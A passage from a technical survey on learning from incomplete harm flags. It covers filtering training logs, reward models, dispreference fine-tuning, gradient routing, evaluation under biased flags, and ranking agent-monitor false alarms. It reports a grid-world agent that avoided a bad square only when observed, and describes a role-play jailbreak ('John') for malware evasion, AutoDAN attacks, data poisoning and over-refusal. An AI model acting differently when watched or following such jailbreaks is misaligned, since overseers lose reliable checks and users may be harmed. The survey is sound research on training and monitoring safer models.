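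Flags alone made almost no difference, because the model was still learning to generate the sensitive images in the pool. The subtraction reduced sensitive images in every case, though about one in seven images from the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model still showed an animal. The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the method doesn't compromise image quality. Quality improved on CIFAR-10 when animals were the sensitive class, but it worsened on CelebA when men were, with FID rising by 28%.

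The conditions were also favorable. There were as many flagged images as sensitive ones hidden in the pool, a label frequency of 50%, compared with 10% in the chatbot log. The researchers also knew that the true π was 9.1% and used 10%. Higher values worked even better in some tests. With animals as the sensitive class, a π of 15% to 20% gave both the fewest sensitive images and the best quality. With vehicles, 20% was safest, but 9.1% or below gave better images.

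In a smaller test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 64 pictures of middle-aged men and 16 of the actor Brad Pitt. Another 20 pictures of Pitt formed the flagged set. After ordinary training, 20% of the model's images of middle-aged men showed Pitt. The share was 16% with flags only and 1% with the PU method. nnPU's correction made training diverge in this test, so the researchers replaced negative values of the estimated loss with their absolute value.

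The method removes only the kinds of content that the flagged set represents. If the pool contains every odd digit but people have flagged only 1, 3, 5 and 7, the model will still generate 9. Adding some 9s to the flagged set would correct this, but someone has to notice that they are missing.

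## Safety fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model on a smaller dataset, chosen to change how the model behaves. Unlike the simulated robots of the previous section, a language model has usually seen good medical advice in its earlier training, even if the chatbot's log contains none, and it can write as many new replies to a prompt as the developer wants. The developer can use the flags to clean the log before fine-tuning on it, to learn a reward for reinforcement learning, or to lower the probability of the flagged replies directly. Some harmful replies will stay unflagged, so some newer methods are designed to confine what the network learns from them to parameters that the developer can delete afterwards.

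### Filtering the log before training

Suppose the developer trains a harm classifier on the biased flags (190 for abuse and 10 for false reassurances), removes the 3,000 highest-scoring outputs, and fine-tunes on the rest. The classifier catches 94% of the abuse and 14% of the false reassurances.

| Kind of output | In the log | Removed | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies | 1,000 | 940 | 60 |
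| False reassurances | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |
| Safe outputs | 98,000 | 1,920 | 96,080 |

The training data still contain 920 harmful outputs, 860 of which are false reassurances. The share of harmful outputs has fallen from 2% to 0.95%. A chatbot that copied the filtered log would be abusive about a sixteenth as often as before, but would still falsely reassure patients 0.89% of the time, down from 1%. If the classifier can't tell true reassurances from false ones, it also removes 14% of the true ones, so the share of reassurances that are false stays at one in five.

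The developer could lower the threshold until the filter removes all 5,000 medical reassurances. That would discard 4,000 good answers, and the chatbot would then answer such questions the way its earlier training taught it to. Filters that catch nearly all harmful data tend to remove a lot of harmless data too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it marks are hazardous, so it removes over 8% of the training data.

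They also cite evidence from data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The number of examples needed to change a model's behavior stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. The comparison is loose because nobody designed the false reassurances to have an effect, as attackers do with their examples. Still, the evidence is a reason to judge a filter by the number of harmful outputs it leaves as well as by their share.

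Filtering needs flags on every kind of harm the developer wants to remove. To set the threshold, it also needs either SCAR or known flagging probabilities. If people flag only abuse and the filter never marks a medical answer, all 1,000 false reassurances stay in the training data. Their share rises from 1% to 1.03% because the filter has removed 3,000 other outputs.

### Learning a reward from incomplete feedback

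Wang and colleagues developed ImplicitRM to train reward models on actions such as copying a response. The method allows for both missing and biased labels. Here, the labeled "positive" examples are approved responses.

Let f be the estimated chance that a user likes a response and t the estimated chance that the user is inclined to act. A user copies a response only if both are true, so only one of the four possible groups of responses produces copies. The last column gives the chance that an uncopied response belongs to each group when f = 0.5 and t = 0.1.

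| Group | Likes it? | Inclined to act? | Chance if the user did not copy it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | (1 − f)t/(1 − ft) | 5% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | f(1 − t)/(1 − ft) | 47% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | (1 − f)(1 − t)/(1 − ft) | 47% |

Two small networks, which both read the internal representations of a frozen language model, estimate f and t. Training repeats these steps:

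1. Estimate f and t for a batch of responses.
2. Calculate the chances in the table and hold them fixed.
3. Let w be 1 for a copied response and the "positive and passive" chance for any other. Update the first network to reduce −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f).
4. Let v be 1 for a copied response and the "negative and active" chance for any other. Update the second network to reduce −v log t − (1 − v) log(1 − t).

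This is nearly the expectation-maximization procedure of Bekker and colleagues from the section on nonrandom flagging. Both procedures use the same formula for a missed positive, and working out the gradients shows that they also update the two networks in the same way, apart from a small constant that Wang and colleagues add for stability. ImplicitRM therefore has the same difficulty. The copies determine only the product ft, so, as with the double logistic model, the objective does not identify which of the two networks describes approval.

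Wang and colleagues prove that the loss in step 3 is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the loss the true labels would give. The proof assumes that the chances in step 2 are already correct. They are correct if f and t are correct, but the purpose of training is to find the correct f and t.

The experiments don't show whether the method corrects biased feedback. They start from datasets with complete ratings and hide some of the labels. According to the paper's appendix, every liked response first triggers an action, and the researchers then mask positive labels at random until the desired share remains. Every good response therefore appears to have the same chance of keeping its label, a condition called "selected completely at random" (SCAR).

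On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of answers rated for the severity of any harm, ImplicitRM's rewards explained 79% of the variation in the true labels (an R² of 0.79). The naive method, which treats every unlabeled response as bad, had an R² of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for uPU, 0.65 for nnPU and 0.75 for the best alternative. On UltraFeedback, which rates general quality, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method was about 0.65 when 10% of the good responses had labels and 0.10 when 90% did. These gains are substantial, but they can't come from correcting a bias in the labels if the labels were a random sample of the good responses.

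Wang and colleagues also froze the network for t, users' inclination to act, and saw R² fall, which they take as evidence that t varies between responses. But a frozen network that never learned t would also get a constant t wrong, so the test doesn't distinguish a varying t from a constant one.

They then used the rewards to fine-tune two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for 20 steps. Each policy wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from their relative scores. For harmful requests, the table shows the percentage of responses that a language model judged safe. SelectMix is a method for training with noisy labels.

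| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Naive | 83.8 | 90.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelectMix | 90.3 | 94.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ImplicitRM | 92.6 | 97.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Naive | 90.8 | 92.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | SelectMix | 95.8 | 95.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | ImplicitRM | 98.2 | 98.7 | 89.7 |

Better rewards led to safer policies in every column. In one example, a user asked how to hide malware from antivirus software and requested two answers, one from the model itself and one from an unrestricted character named John. The policies trained with the naive and SelectMix rewards refused as themselves, but the SelectMix policy then listed evasion techniques as John. The ImplicitRM policy refused in both roles. The comparison omits the policies' scores from before reinforcement learning, so it shows which reward is better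 but not how much the training helped overall.

A developer who has flags instead of approvals could use the same method, with f as the chance that an answer is harmful, t as the chance that someone flags a harmful answer, and 1 − f as the reward. If nobody flags false reassurances, positivity fails again, and the method may score these answers as harmless and give them the full reward.

Reinforcement learning can also turn small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. With a penalty of strength λ for departing from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to total 1. Suppose the chatbot answers a question about chest pain with reassurance half the time and with advice to see a doctor the other half. A fifth of the reassurances are false, so a correct reward model gives reassurance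 a reward of 0.8 and the advice a reward of 1.

With λ = 0.1, the share of reassurances falls from 50% to 12%. With λ = 0.001, the value that Wang and colleagues used, it falls to almost zero, even though four in five reassurances were right. A run of 20 steps would stop well short of this optimum. If people flag only abuse, both replies score 1 and the chatbot still reassures half of its patients.

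### Lowering the probability of flagged replies

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the flagged replies. The usual starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply in a pair relative to the worse one. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue that the "better" replies in safety datasets are often harmful too, and that DPO therefore teaches the model some of the harmful behavior it should remove. They keep only the replies that people marked as harmful.

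As with the image generators of the previous section, pushing the flagged examples down and doing nothing else can ruin the model. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), prevents this with replies that the model has written itself. Let q(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply y, and q₀(y) the probability under the original model. For a prompt with a flagged reply, the loss is

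L = −log σ(βA − αB),

where σ is the logistic function, A is the average of log[q(y)/q₀(y)] over the model's own replies to the prompt, and B is the same quantity for the flagged reply. Duan and colleagues used 11 replies per prompt and set α and β to 0.1.

At the start, A and B are zero and the loss is 0.69. If an update lowered the log-probability of the flagged reply by 10 and left those of the model's own replies unchanged, the loss would fall to 0.31. If a cruder update lowered all of them by 10, A and B would cancel and the loss would stay at 0.69. Without A, the cruder update would also reduce the loss to 0.31.

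Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on flagged replies to about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Separate reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the original.

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
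| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |
| D2O without its own replies | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
| D2O, own replies written without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8 |
| DPO on the same data | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 |
| DPO on the full human-labeled dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2 |

D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, even though DPO used 23 times as many human labels. Helpfulness also fell, by an amount that Duan and colleagues call non-negligible. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, did not change.

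The fourth row matters most for learning from unlabeled data. In the full method, the model writes replies under instructions that include moral guidance, so most of them are harmless from the start. Without the instructions, nearly all of the improvement disappears. D2O treats the model's own replies as acceptable, much as the naive classifier treats the pool as safe, and does not correct for the harmful ones. Duan and colleagues argue that averaging over many replies smooths out an occasional bad one, but this works only if bad replies are a minority.

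Suppose someone flags a false reassurance about heart attack symptoms, and the chatbot still gives false reassurances to that prompt 60% of the time. Six or seven of its 11 replies will be variations on the flagged one. The loss pushes the flagged reply down but pushes these variations up, with a total force 60% as strong as the push on the flagged reply. A correction similar to the PU risk would weight each reply by its probability of being safe, but that requires a harm classifier that recognizes false reassurances.

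D2O makes no estimates that depend on SCAR, but it trains only on prompts that have a flagged reply. If people flag only abusive replies, the training data includes no medical questions, so any improvement in medical answers would have to come from generalization.

*Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents PT-ALIGN, a method that does not use a flagged set. Guided by fewer than 50 human annotations, a model writes a safe answer and a deliberately toxic one to each of about 16,000 dangerous instructions. It then learns, word by word, to imitate the safe answers and avoid the toxic ones. For a word with probability p in a toxic answer, the loss is −log(1 − p), which levels off for unlikely words, as the loss for sensitive images did. The penalty starts at the first word where the two answers differ.

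On LLaMA2-13B, the method cut an automatic harm score from 2.21 to 0.30, compared with 0.43 for imitating the safe answers alone. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that searches for prompts that get around a model's safety training, fell from 29.4% to 0.5%. Xu and colleagues also report that training with toxic answers helps preserve helpfulness. The model scored 81.4% on the helpfulness part of a multiple-choice test when trained with them and 76.3% when trained without them, a difference of three answers out of 59.

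PT-ALIGN makes no assumption about how people flag examples, but it covers only the ten categories of harm on its list, such as malware, fraud and hate speech. Its instructions are meant to provoke harmful answers. False reassurances, however, come in response to innocent questions from worried people, so a developer would have to think of this harm and add it to the list.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, use labeled examples of good answers instead of harmful ones. A stronger model supplies one good answer per prompt, and the small model's own answers form the unlabeled set. The small model scores each of its answers against the good one and shifts probability toward the highest-scoring answers. Because some unlabeled answers may be as good as the example, the method doesn't treat a low score as proof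 that an answer is bad. They tested the method on writing, mathematics and image captioning. A safety version would depend on the small model scoring, for example, its own reassurance below the stronger model's referral to a doctor.

### Confining unflagged harm to removable parameters

Normally any training example can change any parameter of a network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which examples change which parameters:

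1. Add extra neurons to the network.
2. Train on all the data, but direct what the network learns from labeled target text mainly into the extra neurons.
3. Delete the extra neurons, and fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

Unlike simply filtering out the labeled text, using the labels in step 2 also affects what the model learns from unlabeled target text. After some training, the extra neurons contain features that help to predict the target text. These features are also active on unlabeled target text and reduce the error there, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

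Researchers tested gradient routing on a small language model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention forests or trees as the target. When every target story had a label, filtering most durably removed the model's ability to predict such stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 target stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers routed.

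One alternative used a completely separate module for labeled target stories. It failed whenever labels were missing, because the module for ordinary stories learned from the unlabeled target stories and the other module was not used on them. Absorption therefore seems to require the removable neurons to stay active on all text.

Shilov and colleagues refined the technique into selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network, such as one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Labeled target text updates only the reserved part. Text labeled as safe updates only the rest, with the reserved part switched off, and unlabeled text updates the whole network.

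In their first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with the goal of removing its Spanish. They left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabeled. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once a few unlabeled stories were included. With masking, it improved much more slowly. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish words and word fragments, but after the deletion its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. This is a leakage of 0.7%, whereas filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2% until 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled, and larger models leaked less than smaller ones.

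In the second experiment, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier assigned each article one topic, so the unlabeled biology consisted of passages in articles on other subjects. In the table, a loss of 38% means that the model knows as much as an unfiltered one trained with 38% less computation. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

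| Subject | Biology filter | Broad filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The two filters removed 95% to 96% of the biology knowledge, and masking removed 99%. The filtered models gained general knowledge because other articles replaced the ones removed. Models trained with masking or the broad filter needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method recovered it in 50 steps.

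The chatbot differs from these experiments in several ways. Its label frequency is 10%, so 90% of the harm is unlabeled, whereas the leakage measurements stop at 40%. Masking also needs some text labeled as safe, which was 10% to 25% of the ordinary text in these experiments. If the chatbot's developer treated a random tenth of the log as safe, that tenth would contain about 200 harmful outputs. Finally, the unlabeled Spanish stories were chosen at random, so SCAR holds in these experiments too.

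Cloud and colleagues tested scarcer labels in a small grid world, where an agent should walk to one kind of square and avoid another. The reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under observation. An agent trained on all episodes in the ordinary way learned to avoid the bad square when that square was under observation and to seek it out otherwise. An agent trained with gradient routing did about as well with 5% of squares observed as the alternatives did with 30%. The observed squares were again chosen at random.

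Some evidence suggests that labels covering only part of a subject can also affect how a model handles the rest of it. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one position in a language model's internal representation, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. In a larger model, they routed 20 virology terms, then deleted the part of the model those terms were routed to and did some retraining. The model remained worse at virology texts even when they excluded those 20 terms from the measurement.

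Absorption thus reaches related material, such as viruses and vaccines, which appear in the same articles. An insult has little in common with a calm, mistaken answer about chest pain, so if people flag only abuse, there is no reason to expect the removable neurons to absorb false reassurances. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies a case closer to this one, in which the monitors that supply the labels have systematic blind spots. It routes gradients into small add-on modules of a frozen, pretrained model, which would suit fine-tuning, and uses models with up to 32 billion parameters.

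Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a separate module for each of several categories of dangerous knowledge, so the developer can switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else. The researchers found evidence that one such model can replace several models, each trained with a different category filtered out. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, notes that nobody has tested the method at the scale of the most capable models, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

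False reassurance is probably a case of this kind. The chatbot uses the same vocabulary and medical knowledge to write true and false reassurances, so a module that absorbed the false ones could easily absorb the true ones too.

### Harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse requests it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a depressed user who asks for ways to end their life. A flat refusal avoids the harm but leaves the person without help, while a better reply declines and offers a crisis hotline. The studies differ in what they checked besides harm.

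| Method | Test of harm | Test of other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, gradient routing and masking | Prediction of the unwanted text | Prediction of other text |
| ImplicitRM | Three sets of harmful requests | None reported |
| D2O | Harmfulness of replies to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Helpfulness on such prompts, and MMLU |
| PT-ALIGN | Harm scores, multiple-choice questions and attacks | Multiple-choice tests, including MMLU |
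| Self-MOA | Six sets of attacks and a broad safety benchmark | Replies to three sets of harmless prompts |

ImplicitRM's judge counts a refusal as safe, and all of its test prompts were harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. D2O's helpfulness score might reflect some needless refusals, but most multiple-choice tests can't detect them because the model only has to pick an answer. Prediction tests measure what information a model has learned, not whether it will give that information in a response.

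Saha and colleagues' Self-MOA is the only method in the table with a dedicated test on harmless prompts, some of which come from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous. Self-MOA replaces human flags with two automatic evaluators, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It generates new attacks on the model, collects the replies and trains the model on pairs that the evaluators have scored. Four small models trained this way were 17.1% safer against attacks than when they were trained on about 70,000 human-labeled comparisons, and Self-MOA used as little as an eleventh of the data. Any harm that the safety evaluator misses also goes unflagged. The training gave safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness a weight of 0.01, which could easily make a model refuse too much.

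## Measuring success without outputs certified safe

After building a filter or fine-tuning a chatbot, a developer needs to know how much harm remains. Ordinary evaluation compares a system's decisions with the right answers for both harmful and safe outputs, but here the developer knows the right answer only for the flagged outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that many published PU methods avoid this problem by tuning their settings on a validation set that includes negatives, which real users of PU learning don't have.

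### What held-out flags can measure

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that a filter marks, and precision is the share of marked outputs that are harmful. Under SCAR, flagged outputs are a random sample of all harmful outputs, so a developer can estimate recall by keeping some flagged outputs out of training and measuring the share of them that the filter marks. With 40 held-out flagged outputs and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

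Precision also requires π:

precision = π × recall / (share of the pool marked).

The numerator is the share of the pool that is both harmful and marked. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this formula and a similar one for the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that the filter marks:

false-alarm rate = (share of the pool marked − π × recall) / (1 − π).

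They also correct the AUC, which compares the scores of random harmful and safe outputs. A developer without safe examples can only compare flagged outputs with random pool outputs. With probability π the pool output is itself harmful, and the flagged one then scores higher half the time. Therefore

AUC against the pool = π/2 + (1 − π) × true AUC.

If half of the pool is harmful, a perfect classifier scores only 0.75 against the pool. At π = 2% it scores 0.99, so the correction hardly matters when harm is rare.

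If a share w of the flags is wrong, but the wrong ones are a random sample of safe outputs, then

recall = [(1 − π) × (share of flags marked) − w × (share of the pool marked)] / (1 − w − π).

Suppose a quarter of the flags are wrong, 2% of the pool is harmful (π = 2%), and a filter marks 41% of the flagged outputs and 3% of the pool. The filter's true recall is then 54%. Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on twelve datasets, with up to a quarter of the flags wrong, and found them effective.

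A developer can choose between filters without knowing π. Bekker and Davis describe a substitute for the F1 score, recall² / (share of the pool marked), which equals precision × recall / π. Since π is the same for every filter, the filter with the highest value also has the highest product of precision and recall.

### When the flags favor obvious harms

All of these formulas for recall assume that the correct flags are representative. The filter in the previous section marks 3,000 outputs, including 940 of the 1,000 abusive replies and 140 of the 1,000 false reassurances. If 95% of the flags are on abuse, the developer measures a recall of

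0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%.

The table shows what the developer would then calculate, even with the correct π of 2%. The AUC calculation uses the filter's yes-or-no verdict as the score.

| Measure | Calculated from the flags | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 54% |
| Precision | 60% | 36% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 200 | 920 |

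A SCAR-based estimator gives a π of 1.05% for these flags. With that π, the calculated precision would be 32%, which is close to the true value only because two errors cancel. The calculated number of missed harms would fall further, to 105.

The biased flags can also lead the developer to choose the wrong filter. Suppose a stricter filter marks everything this one does and all the remaining medical reassurances, 7,300 outputs in total. Its true recall is 97%. On Bekker and Davis's criterion, the biased flags give the original filter a score of 27 and the stricter one 12. With representative flags the scores would be 9.7 and 12.9, so the stricter filter would win. (The F1 score itself rates the two about equally, at 43% and 42%.)

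Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when doctors learn the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for a definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces verification bias to Begg and Greenes (1983).

A developer who knows the flagging probabilities can weight each held-out flag by 1/e(x), which gives the correct recall of 54% on average. But a held-out fifth of the flags contains only about two false reassurances, so the estimate of overall recall is about 47%, 72% or 97%, depending on whether the filter marks neither, one or both. The flagging probabilities may also be wrong. Kumagai and colleagues prove a bound on how much such errors distort their AUC objective, and the bound grows as the lowest estimated flagging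 probability approaches zero.

### Labeling a random sample

The more reliable remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the log. In 3,000 random outputs, they would find about 60 harmful ones, roughly half of them false reassurances. This would give an estimate of 2% for π, plus or minus half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The filter would have marked about 32 of the 60, so its estimated recall would be 54%, plus or minus 13 points.

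A smaller sample is enough to show that recall is below 90%. The experts could label 1,000 of the 97,000 outputs that the filter did not mark. If recall were 90%, they would expect to find two harmful outputs, and the chance of finding nine or more would be about 3 in 10,000. They would actually find about nine, nearly all of them false reassurances. Labeling 300 of the outputs the filter marked would show that precision is about 36%. Together, the 1,300 labels would put recall between roughly 40% and 70%.

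If the experts found no harm in 1,000 unmarked outputs, the developer could be 95% confident that the harmful share was below 0.3%, but that would still allow for about 290 missed harms.

The sample must come from the system that the developer wants to evaluate. A fine-tuned chatbot writes new replies, so labels on the old log don't measure its rate of harm. The reviewers also have to recognize the harm. If they miss half of the false reassurances, the audit will count only the other half.

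### Sampling by score

Random audits require a lot of labeling because most of the sampled outputs are safe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest reduces this work when it measures the share of views that go to policy-violating content. User reports can't replace this measurement, because in Pinterest's data they correlated only weakly with it.

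The method has four steps:

1. Give each item a weight equal to its number of views multiplied by the sum of its risk score and a small constant.
2. Draw a sample in which each item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
3. Label the sample.
4. Divide each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection.

The small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Step 4 removes the bias from the scores by making an item with a tenth of the usual chance count ten times as much. This is the same inverse weighting as for flags, except that the developer knows the probabilities, having set them.

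Using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas. In a simulation, using them narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. But relying on the scores too heavily widened the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores. Making the scores less accurate left the estimates unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63%.

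The gain is smaller for harms that the score does not detect. Suppose reviewers again label 3,000 chatbot outputs, this time taking 500 from those the filter marked and 2,500 from the rest. They would find about 204 harmful outputs instead of 60, but the margin of error for π would shrink only from 0.50 to 0.39 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false reassurances among the unmarked outputs. If the filter marked 94% of both kinds of harm, the same 3,000 labels would give a margin of 0.18 points.

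The developer may also want labels to retrain the filter. Active learning, which uses the current classifier to help choose what people label next, can repeat the bias of the original flags. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, 1.34% of which were hate speech against a religious group. The initial labeled set contained 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each strategy then chose 1,000 more comments for labeling. The table shows the final classifier's results for four of the nine strategies.

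| How the strategy chooses comments | F1 | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 13% | 49% | 17% |
| Classifier is least confident | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Least like the labeled comments | 16% | 53% | 55% |
| Least like the labeled comments, half from predicted hate speech | 18% | 34% | 37% |

Choosing the comments the classifier was least confident about did worse than choosing at random. The classifier had learned from hate against Muslims and was confident that hate against other religions was harmless, so this strategy seldom selected comments containing it. Choosing comments unlike the labeled ones found far more hate against other religions. The strategy with the best F1 score had much lower recall on the missing groups than this second strategy, so a developer who looked only at F1 would choose the wrong one.

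No strategy produced a good classifier, since precision stayed below 20%. On news articles, where the topics were easier to tell apart, nearly every strategy found most of the missing subgroup. False reassurances are probably more like the hate speech case, because they resemble good medical advice.

Labels that a classifier selects this way can't replace a random audit. Silcock and Löwe note that the statistical methods for correcting a classifier's errors require every document to have a known, positive chance of selection.

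### Letting a language model do the labeling

Pinterest now has a language model label most of its samples, which cuts labeling costs by about 95%. At that price, a developer could have a model label the entire chatbot log, which might make flags and PU learning seem unnecessary.

When harm is rare, however, even a low false-alarm rate distorts the result. Suppose the model recognizes 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly marks 1% of safe ones. It would mark 1,800 harmful outputs and 980 safe ones, giving an estimate of 2.8% instead of 2%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when only 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. They use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

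π = (share the model marks − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

In the example this gives (2.78 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 2%.

The correction requires the model's error rates, and estimating them from biased flags brings back the earlier problem. Suppose the model detects 95% of abuse but only 20% of false reassurances, never marks a safe output, and marks 1.15% of the log overall. A developer who measures its recall on the biased flagged set gets 91%, so the correction raises the estimate only to 1.26%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people check a random part of the probability sample that the model labels.

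### A judge against PU methods on agent alarms

Yan and colleagues compared a language-model judge with PU learning at finding monitors' false alarms, with safe trajectories as the labeled class. For each of four combinations of dataset and monitor, they had 40 trajectories verified as safe and a few hundred unlabeled alarms for training. The task was to rank 510 other alarms, 239 of them false, so that reviewers would see the false ones first.

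The monitor's decision creates an extreme selection bias. All the labeled trajectories passed the monitor, so the labeling probability e(x) is zero for every alarm, and positivity fails completely. Under SCAR, the ratio of unlabeled share to labeled share is a ceiling on π. This ratio was between 1% and 2.4%, while the true share of false alarms was 39% to 58%. Yan and colleagues use the ratio as a training setting and do not claim that it estimates the share of false alarms.

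Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to separate the verified-safe trajectories from the alarms. Its boundary shows where the monitor begins to raise alarms, not where behavior becomes unsafe.
2. Move the internal representations of the safe trajectories toward this boundary, so that they resemble alarms more closely.
3. Train a model to rank these safe trajectories above the alarms, with less pressure to push down alarms that look false.
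4. Train three such models from different starting points, and train a final model to reproduce the ranking on which they agree.
5. Adjust the final ranking using each alarm's similarity to the safe trajectories and to other alarms.

The table compares this method with PULDA, the best of eight existing PU methods by average precision, and with a judge that read each trajectory, the task and the safety policy. Average precision is higher when false alarms come earlier in the ranking. The last three columns give the number of false alarms among the first 27, 52 and 104 alarms that reviewers would read. The bottom row gives the expected results for a random order.

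| Ranking | Average precision | First 27 | First 52 | First 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' method | 64.4% | 22.7 | 37.0 | 65.0 |
| PULDA | 59.2% | 17.0 | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 57.8% | 18.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Monitor's own scores | 53.4% | 12.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Random order | about 49% | 12.6 | 24.4 | 48.9 |

The monitor's scores were no better than chance at identifying its own mistakes. The judge did better at the top of the list, but over the first 104 alarms it was also close to chance. Although the new method was the best throughout, about four of its first 27 alarms were genuine, so nobody could safely dismiss them unread. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review.

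In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 638 of them false, the method found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of its ranking, compared with 66 for PULDA. The researchers did not report results for the judge on this test.

The study is weak evidence against judges in general. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and it had no access to the 40 safe examples that the PU methods used. A current model might well outperform every method in the table. The study also doesn't show how the older PU methods would perform with the true share as π, because Yan and colleagues set π to the ratio of 1% to 2.4% and tried multiples only up to eight times that, which is at most 19%.

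### Checking the judge with a few human labels

PU learning can also help find a judge's mistakes. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces PUAUDIT, a method for judges that choose the better of two answers. The labeled positives are verdicts that people have confirmed, and the unlabeled pool contains verdicts nobody has checked. PUAUDIT represents each verdict by the difference between the internal representations of the winning and losing answers. It then matches a fixed fraction of the pool to the confirmed verdicts, pairing those whose differences point in similar directions, and reverses the verdicts that match poorly.

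Mistral-7B's agreement with people rose on all six types of question. The largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, but reversing every verdict would have given 62.4%. A rise from 50.2% to 64.6% on another type is more convincing, because reversing every verdict there would have gained nothing. Results for other judges were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B improved on four types and got slightly worse on two. Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, improved on two types, but its agreement on a third fell from 64.2% to 52.3%.

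PUAUDIT's theoretical guarantee assumes SCAR, meaning that the confirmed verdicts have the same distribution as all correct ones. The method also needs the share of correct verdicts, which the researchers estimate from human labels that include disagreements with the judge. A developer who had only confirmed verdicts could not make this estimate.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement for a fixed set of confirmed verdicts. It estimates how likely each verdict is to be correct, uses checked verdicts to update the estimates for similar ones, and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. It is no longer strictly PU learning, because it learns from the verdicts that reviewers reject as well as those they confirm.

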